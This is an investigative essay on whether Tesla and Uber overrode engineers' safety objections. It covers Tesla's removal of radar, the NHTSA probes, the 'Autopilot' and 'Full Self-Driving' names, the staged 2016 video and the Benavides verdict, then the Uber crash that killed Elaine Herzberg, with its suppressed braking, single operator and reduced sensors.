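The engineers reportedly feared that something would blind the cameras, and NHTSA has been investigating crashes of this kind since October 2024. The investigation began with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which according to Electrek is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. The case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the upgrade, according to Bloomberg's report in Transport Topics.

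The defect that NHTSA alleges is in how FSD handles poor visibility, not the missing radar. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA's first letter to Tesla about these crashes, described the alleged defect as a failure to detect poor visibility fully or respond to it appropriately. By July 2026 NHTSA had narrowed this to a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system", the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. Tesla might be able to fix that with better software and earlier warnings, so even a recall would not establish that the company should have kept radar.

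Tesla developed this software in mid-2021, as it began the switch to cameras alone. Somebody at the company evidently recognised the risk of a blinded camera and worked on a way to handle it, as a careful company does when it removes a sensor. But the software seems to have worked badly. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's own responses in which the warning came too late or not at all. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might well have helped, because it is good at detecting a moving car through fog or dust. However, NHTSA does not say whether the vehicles ahead were moving, and software often ignores radar echoes from stopped ones.

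The timing of Tesla's improvements doesn't look good either. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on it on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection software the next day, seven months after the death. Also in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking at the road is more likely to miss a silent yellow message, and the warning matters more in a car without radar. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers.

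### "Radar Saves Us"

That question is one of 24 in NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026. The fourth concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA already had the document, although Electrek wrote that Tesla had until 12 August to hand it over. Tesla had submitted it in response to the 2024 letter requesting every test, study and analysis that might relate to how FSD performs in poor visibility.

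NHTSA is now asking for emails, meeting notes, chat messages and entries in Tesla's task tracker that discuss why someone wrote the document or who reviewed it. It also wants the supporting test records and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. NHTSA says that the document "appears particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

The public does not know who wrote "Radar Saves Us", when, or what is in it. Electrek concedes that it doesn't know either, then guesses from the title that the document "almost certainly" contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. The title is not enough to support that. The date matters as much as the contents, because a document from before May 2021 could record an engineering objection made at the time, while one from 2024 would show what Tesla understood after the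 crashes and might reveal very little about the original decision. NHTSA has asked for the creation date, authors and editing history of everything Tesla submits, so it should be able to tell when the document was written.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer or risk fines of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency agreed the next day and set a new deadline of 23 September. The eight include the request about "Radar Saves Us" and the one for validation work from before and after the switch to cameras. Tesla said it needed more time than the original deadline allowed to locate and compile the items for both.

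Tesla's answers to these two requests do not appear to be public, and the case appears to still be open. Tesla may still have answered, since companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. The public may not see the answers until long after the agency does, if at all.

### The phantom-braking case

On the day it sent that letter, NHTSA announced that it had closed its other long investigation of Tesla's driver assistance, into phantom braking, with a much better outcome for the company. The agency had opened the case in February 2022. Complaints to the agency had more than tripled in the seven weeks before that. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) put the number of cars at about 416,000, a number that later grew to 695,000.

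NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 unique incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records. None was a crash. The cars typically slowed for one to three seconds, stayed in their lanes and did not stop. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

Many drivers reported that the braking happened in sunny weather with shadows on the road. Radar can't detect a shadow, so at least some of these errors probably came from the cameras. That fits the agency's observation that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the loss of radar. But complaints also rose with publicity, including news of a recall in late 2021 over a software update that could set off emergency braking in nearly 12,000 cars testing FSD. Complaints have continued to fall since Tesla's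 software updates, with only three in the first half of 2026.

Tesla seems to have largely fixed the false braking without putting radar back, which supports Musk up to a point. But this does not address the engineers' reported warning that the car would fail to notice something real.

Fixing false braking by making the car less ready to brake can even make missed hazards more likely. NHTSA appears to have this risk in mind. In its July letter, it asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to describe any trade-offs, including changes in how often the system missed a real hazard.

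### Kittens in the dark

In October 2026, Musk described a limit of Tesla's current system when the company extended the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10pm to 11pm. He wrote that the main reason it did not run later was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk admits Tesla Robotaxi struggles to see pets at night. Lidar doesn't*, notes that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025.

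Lambert treats the remark as an admission that Tesla needs lidar or radar. He has a point about lidar, which supplies its own light and would measure a kitten's shape whatever its colour. But the coarse radar that Tesla removed in 2021 might easily have missed a kitten, which returns only a faint echo. So the remark is evidence against relying on cameras alone in a driverless car, but it adds little to the case that removing the old radar was a mistake. Closing the service at night is a sensible way to deal with a known weakness, but an owner using FSD has no such restriction.

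### Was it an override?

Tesla probably did overrule some of its engineers. They had relevant knowledge and made a specific objection, that cameras would fail in rain or bright sun. According to the Post, they tried to change Musk's mind before the May 2021 announcement, which meets the timing requirement. This account comes from anonymous people speaking afterwards, but the New York Times had separately reported that many Tesla engineers questioned whether cameras alone were safe enough.

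Musk probably knew of the objection, though this is not quite proven. The Post reports that he was unconvinced, which implies that somebody tried to convince him, but no published email or named witness shows what he heard. If he did hear the objection, he clearly rejected it, because Tesla removed the radar.

The evidence does not establish that Tesla removed radar for commercial reasons, though cost very probably played a part. Musk made a technical case for the removal at the time, some engineers agreed with him, and nobody has shown that his case was a pretext. Unless someone does, the removal counts as a technical decision, possibly a bad one, that Musk made against the advice of some of his engineers, and perhaps as an override. Test results from before May 2021 would show whether Tesla had grounds to believe that its cars were safer without radar. If Tesla had no such results, or if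 they were bad, the cost explanation would be much harder to reject.

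## Did Tesla's engineers support the name and dates given to "Full Self-Driving"?

On 19 October 2016 Musk announced that every new Tesla would be built with all the hardware it needed for Level 5 autonomy, the top of the SAE scale, at which a car can drive itself in any conditions a human driver could handle. The announcement surprised the engineering team, and some members felt he was promising something impossible, according to the New York Times investigation in the Deccan Herald.

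Later events supported the doubters. Ten months after the announcement, Tesla released a revised computer with an extra processor, according to TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*, a history of the system published in September 2026. The extra processor was a backup, because a self-driving car has to cope if a chip fails. Musk had turned down Hal Ockerse's proposal for backup hardware two years earlier. In 2019 Tesla replaced the computer again with one built around its own chip.

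### What the Wall Street Journal reported in 2017

In August 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported resistance to Musk's plans inside the Autopilot team. According to the Journal, an engineer named Evan Nakano warned that the first version of Autopilot wasn't ready shortly before Tesla released it in October 2015. *Elon Musk’s Lofty Autopilot Promises Rankled Tesla Engineers, According to Report* (Edelstein, 2017) quotes his resignation letter, in which he blamed "reckless decision making that has potentially put customer lives at risk".

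Nakano objected in writing and under his own name, which none of the engineers who reportedly opposed removing radar are known to have done. His warning came about seven months before Joshua Brown's death, so it wasn't hindsight. But the quoted accusation is general and doesn't identify the fault he had in mind or the person who dismissed his warning.

The Journal also reported that, at a meeting after the October 2016 announcement, someone asked Sterling Anderson, the director of Autopilot, how Tesla could call the product "Full Self-Driving". Employees recalled that he answered, "This was Elon's decision." His answer is good evidence that Musk chose the name, but weaker evidence that Musk overruled him, because Anderson may never have told Musk what he thought of it.

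Anderson left Tesla before the end of the year and later started Aurora, a self-driving company. His successor lasted less than six months. The Journal counted at least ten engineers and four top managers who had left the team in recent months, and it linked the departures to disputes over deadlines, design and marketing. Tesla replied that it was losing engineers to other technology companies in a competitive market. Both explanations are plausible, and the number of departures is weak evidence for either unless we know why each person left.

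### "Autopilot" or "Copilot"

The argument about names began before Tesla had a product to sell. Tesla first called the project "advanced driver assistance". Executives led by Musk then settled on "Autopilot", although some engineers thought the name misleading and preferred "Copilot" or something else, three people told the New York Times. The name is defensible because an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot to supervise it, but pilots are trained in what their autopilot can't do, and most car buyers have no such training.

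Anderson made a similar objection to the later name. According to two former employees, he told the sales and marketing teams not to call the technology "autonomous" or "self-driving", because this would mislead the public. Tesla soon used "full self driving" as a standard description. By 2017 it was selling a package under that name, and the price eventually reached $10,000.

A commercial motive is easier to show here than in the radar dispute, because a product name has little purpose apart from marketing. Anderson's objection was also specific, and he ran the project. The published accounts again leave unclear what Musk knew, since they describe Anderson warning the marketing staff. An objection to a driver assistance system's name is an engineering objection if the objector worried that the name would make drivers stop watching the road.

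A company can test whether a name misleads people. Tesla commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. The figure appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Most drivers evidently understood the system, but 7% of a large fleet is a lot of people. NHTSA concluded that the word "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control, but Mary Cummings, an expert witness against Tesla, conceded that she had no scientific study showing the term confused users.

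### How Tesla made the 2016 video

Tesla released a promotional video with the hardware announcement. About a week earlier, Musk had emailed the Autopilot team after 2am to stress the demonstration drive's importance. He also dictated the video's opening text, according to *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla’s self-driving capabilities* (2023), a Bloomberg report in The Star about the emails. Viewers read that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that "The car is driving itself."

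In an email that Carscoops quotes, Musk wrote that "it is fine to hardcode some of it", meaning that engineers could write instructions for this one drive and replace them with general software later. He added that he would be telling the world what the car *will* be able to do. His emphasis on "will" suggests that he saw the video as a preview. But the video's opening text and his tweet about it were both in the present tense. The tweet began "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

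Former employees told the New York Times in 2021 that the car in the video followed a kind of 3D route map that customers' cars lacked. They also said the car hit a roadside barrier on Tesla property during filming and needed repairs.

Ashok Elluswamy, a software engineer on the team in 2016 and director of Autopilot software by 2022, confirmed much of this under oath that year. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes his testimony. The team mapped a route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, and drivers took over during test runs. A test car crashed into a fence while the team was trying to show it could park with no driver. This may be the accident the former employees described. Asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not."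 He said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

His testimony is a reason to take the newspaper's anonymous sources more seriously on other matters too, because he agreed with them about the map and the crash even though he still worked for Tesla and defended the video's purpose.

In a filing with California, Tesla reported 550 miles of autonomous testing in the state in 2016, 530 of them in October. The Drive's *Former Tesla Employees Say 2016 ‘Full Self-Driving’ Video Was Staged* counts 182 disengagements, in which the system stopped driving or a person took over. Of these, 97% came between 14 and 17 October, when the car averaged about 2.9 miles between disengagements.

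Electrek's *Here's the real story behind Tesla's 'staged' self-driving video* (2023) defends Tesla on the grounds that the car did drive the route in an unedited take and that the public had known about the repeated attempts since 2017. The first point is fair, but the person in the driver's seat was not there only for legal reasons, since they had to take over every three miles in the days before the video's release.

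### Musk's forecasts

When Tesla announced Autopilot in October 2014, it said that self-driving cars were "still years away from becoming a reality". Musk's forecasts soon became much bolder.

| Date | Musk's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Teslas will drive themselves within about two years | In late 2017 Tesla was selling driver assistance |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself across the US by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not made the drive by late 2021 |
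| 2017 | In about two years, owners will be able to sleep while their cars drive | In 2019 the manual still required "a fully attentive driver" |
| April 2019 | By the end of 2020 at the latest, human intervention will make the car less safe | At the end of 2020 drivers still had to supervise |
| January 2021 | The car will drive itself more reliably than a human this year | In late 2021 a limited group of owners had a test version, which they had to supervise |

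Tesla eventually put driverless cars on the road. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, at first with safety monitors in the cars. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service there with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. By 22 September Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas, including 67 Cybercabs, according to TMTPost. So Musk was right that Tesla could build such a car, but the first forecast in the table was more than seven years early, and the service covered only a small area when it arrived.

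A missed forecast doesn't show that Musk overrode his engineers. To show that, there would have to be evidence that an engineer told him a date was unrealistic and that he announced it anyway for a commercial reason. No published record shows such an exchange about any of these dates, and Musk may have believed every one of them. But his forecasts went from two years in 2015 to less than one in 2021, while someone learning from his mistakes would have started to allow more time. Amnon Shashua of Mobileye thought people shouldn't take such statements too seriously, because Tesla's "end goal is to build a business".

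The evidence most awkward for Tesla is a 2021 email in which one of its lawyers told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the final release of FSD's city-driving feature would remain driver assistance, at Level 2. That same year, Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself. He may have meant a later product, but his listeners could not have known that. The email shows that Tesla gave a regulator a much more modest forecast than it gave investors, but it does not show that Musk rejected an engineer's advice.

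### California's case over the names

In November 2023 the California DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to both product names and to a line on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla answered that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had done nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla said that it had relied on the department's "implicit approval" and that the case violated its right to free speech. Its complaint about the delay has some merit, but the delay doesn't make the names more accurate.

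An administrative law judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the California DMV announced that it had accepted the findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

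Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend either of Tesla's licences. The case involved no damages. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla has nonetheless sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. The lawsuit appears unresolved.

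The ruling supports what Anderson and the engineers who preferred "Copilot" reportedly said about the names. But it concerns advertising from May 2021 onwards, and the DMV didn't need to decide whether anyone inside Tesla had objected.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road and took the car to 62 mph. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

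Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that it had told drivers to stay attentive. The court record supports much of this. The manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, and the car displayed a reminder to keep hands on the wheel each time a driver switched it on. McGee testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely. There was no evidence he had seen the 2016 video, and he did not believe Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

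But McGee also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla's warnings were clear enough, but its design made them easy to ignore. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. It also let drivers use Autopilot on the kind of road its manual warned against, although the NTSB had recommended limits after Brown's death.

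Neither side disputed that McGee's Autopilot package lacked the hardware to ever make the car self-driving. He bought it more than two years after Musk announced that all new Teslas had that hardware.

The two sides also fought over the package of sensor and computer data that Tesla cars normally send the company after a crash. The plaintiffs began asking for the data from this crash in May 2023, and Tesla told them it had never received the complete package. In late 2024 the plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in their favour without a trial.

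Bloom refused, writing in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) that Tesla had possessed the data all along, but that she was not persuaded it had withheld the data wilfully or tried to destroy evidence. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the related legal and expert costs. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025, but this seems to confuse the case with another one in Florida.

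In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) contests claims of defective design and failure to warn. A jury could accept both claims because of weak driver monitoring, so the verdict is not a finding that the name or the forecasts caused the crash. Jurors did hear Musk's statements, which Tesla argued the judge should have excluded.

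Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case appears to be pending. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The cap would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

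## Did a planned demonstration lead Uber to suppress emergency braking?

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 used automated driving, unlike the Tesla in Key Largo, and had an employee at the wheel to take over if the system failed. Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard during the first second of an emergency. In November 2018 Business Insider reported that engineers had restricted the car's emergency manoeuvres while Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), was preparing to demonstrate its progress, including to Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The restriction is well documented, but the reason for it is disputed.

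### The last six seconds

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at 9:58pm, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
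| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
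| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate that she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The sensors tracked her until the impact, but the software first predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds beforehand.

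ATG had also not programmed the system to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. This omission is hard to excuse, because ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers.

The braking design then made things worse. ATG limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a crash required harder or more sudden braking, the software began what the NTSB calls "action suppression". For one second it held back from braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and it gave the operator no warning. If it could still avoid the crash within its limits after that second, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently,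 because ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, grabbed the wheel, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour, mainly for a planned right turn.

The limit on how fast braking could build up may have mattered more than the one-second suppression of braking, which has received most of the attention. Under that limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that began braking immediately within the system's limits would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. If it could have braked at its permitted maximum immediately, it would have hit her at about 18 mph.

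Better prediction would have helped even more. ATG later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

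### Volvo's own brakes

The XC90 came with City Safety, a Volvo system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB two reasons. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so they could easily have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

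Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down without stopping was enough to miss her, because it gave her time to walk clear. But Volvo had an interest in a good result, and it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed for which City Safety's pedestrian detection was designed.

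Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, independently re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would probably have made the crash much less severe, and might have prevented it.

Both technical reasons for switching off emergency braking were genuine, and nobody is known to have objected to the decision or linked it to a demonstration. But ATG had solved both problems by December 2018. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. It could probably have done this before testing on public roads.

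### The "bad experience" document

Business Insider spoke to seven current and former ATG employees and saw internal emails, meeting notes and other documents. It reported that in November 2017 Eric Hanson of the product team sent engineers a document asking them to think about "rider-experience metrics". The document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. One software developer called that "an awfully high bar" for such immature software. Some engineers working on safety problems were aghast, because the easy way to make a ride smoother was to let the car ignore more of what it detected.

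Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. They said these manoeuvres carried a "real-world risk" if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its hard braking.

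ATG's managers had strong reasons to want a good demonstration. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit. It was losing $100 million to $200 million a quarter, according to ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*. Eric Meyhofer, ATG's head, liked to say that it needed to "sizzle". Directors were earning about $1 million a year in salary, bonus and stock, and some employees could earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. One former engineer blamed the bonuses for "everything that drives bad behaviors". Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had since abolished them, but it conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

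Staff called the chief executive's planned trip in one of the cars "Dara's ride". Matousek reported in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* that the trip was due in April 2018 and that the cars were struggling to reach a goal of 13 miles between operator interventions.

### Did the demonstration cause the change?

The two-day gap suggests that the document and the engineers' change may be linked. The document called for fewer "bad experiences", and the engineers removed a likely source of them. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* shows that Uber counted harsh braking among these.

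But that leak described figures Uber was already tracking in March 2017, eight months before Hanson's document, so engineers had a reason to reduce harsh braking before anyone gave them a target for a demonstration. They may also have been discussing the change already, since two days is a short time to analyse and agree on a change to how a car handles emergencies. However, people under pressure to meet a target might well make such a change in a hurry. The earlier emails, or the history of the software change, would show which happened.

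Hanson's document concerned the year-end demonstration, while Khosrowshahi's ride was a separate demonstration planned for the spring. No published document mentions braking in connection with his ride, and there is no evidence that he asked for gentler braking or knew about the change. One employee told Business Insider that milder responses might also make the ride smoother. That is a reasonable inference, but the email gives a different reason for the change.

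The engineers' own reason is credible because phantom braking is dangerous and ATG's software made a lot of mistakes. Several employees said it sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles, although Uber said the cars stopped only for actual branches. Brad Templeton, in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018), doubts that "disabled" is the right word, because ATG may never have had emergency braking that worked well enough to use, but he thinks the leaks suggest that it had a workable system and turned it down. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, but it objected to combining this with not braking when braking could only reduce the force of a crash.

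The engineers' reasoning was weak because it depended entirely on the operator. If they were counting on a person to take over, the car should have alerted that person as soon as it detected an emergency. A false alarm from a buzzer would have been annoying, but it wouldn't have caused a rear-end collision. Templeton could think of no good reason to leave one out. The omission makes this look like poor safety engineering, whatever the motive.

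ATG later removed the suppression altogether and reported no increase in false alarms. By then the software was better and the cars were driving at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the suppression had never been necessary.

The episode doesn't fit the definition of an override very well, because engineers announced the change. Business Insider reports that others were alarmed by the ride-quality target, but it names nobody who objected to the braking change before the crash. One engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer blamed poor communication instead, saying that one team might not know that another had disabled a feature, or that a feature had failed on the test track. If he was right, ATG could have built an unsafe car without any manager deciding to trade safety for a good demonstration.

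The NTSB's final report does not name a demonstration as a cause or contributing factor. That is only weak evidence against the theory, because the investigators concentrated on which safeguards had failed and did not try to establish what managers privately hoped to gain. One would also expect a weak safety culture at a company where a demonstration could influence braking decisions.

Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* has a transcript of Meyhofer and Khosrowshahi answering questions about the investigation at a staff meeting. Meyhofer called the article sensational and said it took people's words out of context. Khosrowshahi said it was not "a true reflection" of ATG, but he also said "We have screwed up" and that Uber was radically changing how it developed and tested its cars. Neither discussed the braking decision.

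The demonstrations probably made managers more willing to accept gentler braking. The published evidence does not establish that they were the reason for it.

### From two operators to one

There is a stronger case for an override in ATG's decision to cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person sat at the wheel and watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October, ATG gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet.

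Employees told managers that someone working alone was more likely to stop paying attention over a long shift, according to Matousek's account of New York Times reporting. They turned out to be right. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, writes that Uber made the change "over the safety concerns of some employees", which suggests that they raised them beforehand.

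Uber replied that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe. That was the official job description, but the NTSB pointed out that a second person can also spot a hazard and remind the driver to pay attention. Vasquez streamed a television show throughout the drive, which she probably would not have done with a colleague sitting next to her.

The motive is also clearer than in the braking case. ATG told the NTSB that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road, and that the tablet had made the second operator's job simple enough for the driver to do. Between September 2017 and the crash, Uber's total test mileage rose from one million to more than three million. In internal documents seen by the New York Times, Uber set a goal of winning approval to test a self-driving service in Arizona by the end of 2018. The name of the person who made the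 decision is missing, as is any record that this person heard the objection.

Business Insider's article says this change let ATG log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. It does not confirm that the upcoming demonstration was the motive for this change too, although Templeton writes that it does. The change also began before Hanson sent out his document, so the document cannot have caused it.

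Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG used video from cameras inside its cars to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. But it rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

### Seven lidars become one

ATG's earlier test car, a Ford Fusion, had seven lidars, seven radars and 20 cameras. The Volvo had one lidar, on its roof. *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents* (2018), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, cites Uber as saying the Volvo also had ten radars and seven cameras, but the NTSB counted eight radars and eleven cameras.

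A lidar on the roof of a tall car cannot detect low objects close to the car. Velodyne, which made the unit, acknowledged a blind spot of roughly three metres around the car and said avoiding pedestrians required lidars on the sides. Velodyne stood to gain from selling more lidars, but former Uber employees also described the blind spot. One said the Volvo failed to detect a delivery truck's lowered tailgate during a test in late 2016 and nearly hit it at 35 mph.

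Another former employee said Uber's explanation was that it "overdid it" with the sensors on the Fusion. When Uber showed the Volvo in September 2016, staff praised its sleeker look. Reuters reports that managers pressed ahead even as "some car engineers voiced caution", but does not say whether they were warning about the lidars in particular.

The reduction to one lidar probably did not cause Herzberg's death. The radar first detected her when she was about 350 feet away, and the lidar detected her less than half a second later, so she was far from the blind spot. The car reported no sensor failures. The greater danger of having one lidar was a low-speed crash. Two of Business Insider's sources said the car did not always detect objects within a couple of metres, and one developer feared that it could have killed a toddler in a parking lot. The Volvo had twelve ultrasonic sensors for short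 distances, but apparently he was still worried.

### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to Meyhofer, the software chief Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February," he wrote. He said that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained, and that repeated bad driving rarely got anyone fired. The Information published the email in December 2018.

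Miller described a car that had driven along a sidewalk for several metres, and said that managers "essentially ignored" the incident until he raised it. He thought Waymo, his former employer, might have grounded its whole fleet in response. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that he wanted a second person back in each car. Fortune (2018) reports that he also urged the unit to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety", which is close to what the NTSB found lacking 20 months later.

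The email is a good contemporaneous record because it has a date, an author and named recipients. The Information also checked the email's claims with 15 former and five current employees, according to Gizmodo. Miller had some reason to be hostile to Uber's management. He was about to leave, and he later joined a company led by Anthony Levandowski, the former head of Uber's self-driving unit, whom Uber had fired. But he sent the email before the crash, to people who could have checked every incident in it.

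Miller's accident figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. ATG's files list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller's email implies about 14 damaged cars in February alone. He blamed operators as well as the technology, so he may have counted crashes in which a person was driving, or scrapes too minor for ATG's list. Uber's records may also have been incomplete.

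The seven recipients did not reply, but Miller's superior told him that the team would look into the matter. Five days of silence is too short to count as a refusal. Miller sent the email months after the braking change and the loss of the second operator, so it does not count as an objection to either. It shows that ATG's leaders had a detailed warning about the test programme and kept the cars on the road while they considered it.

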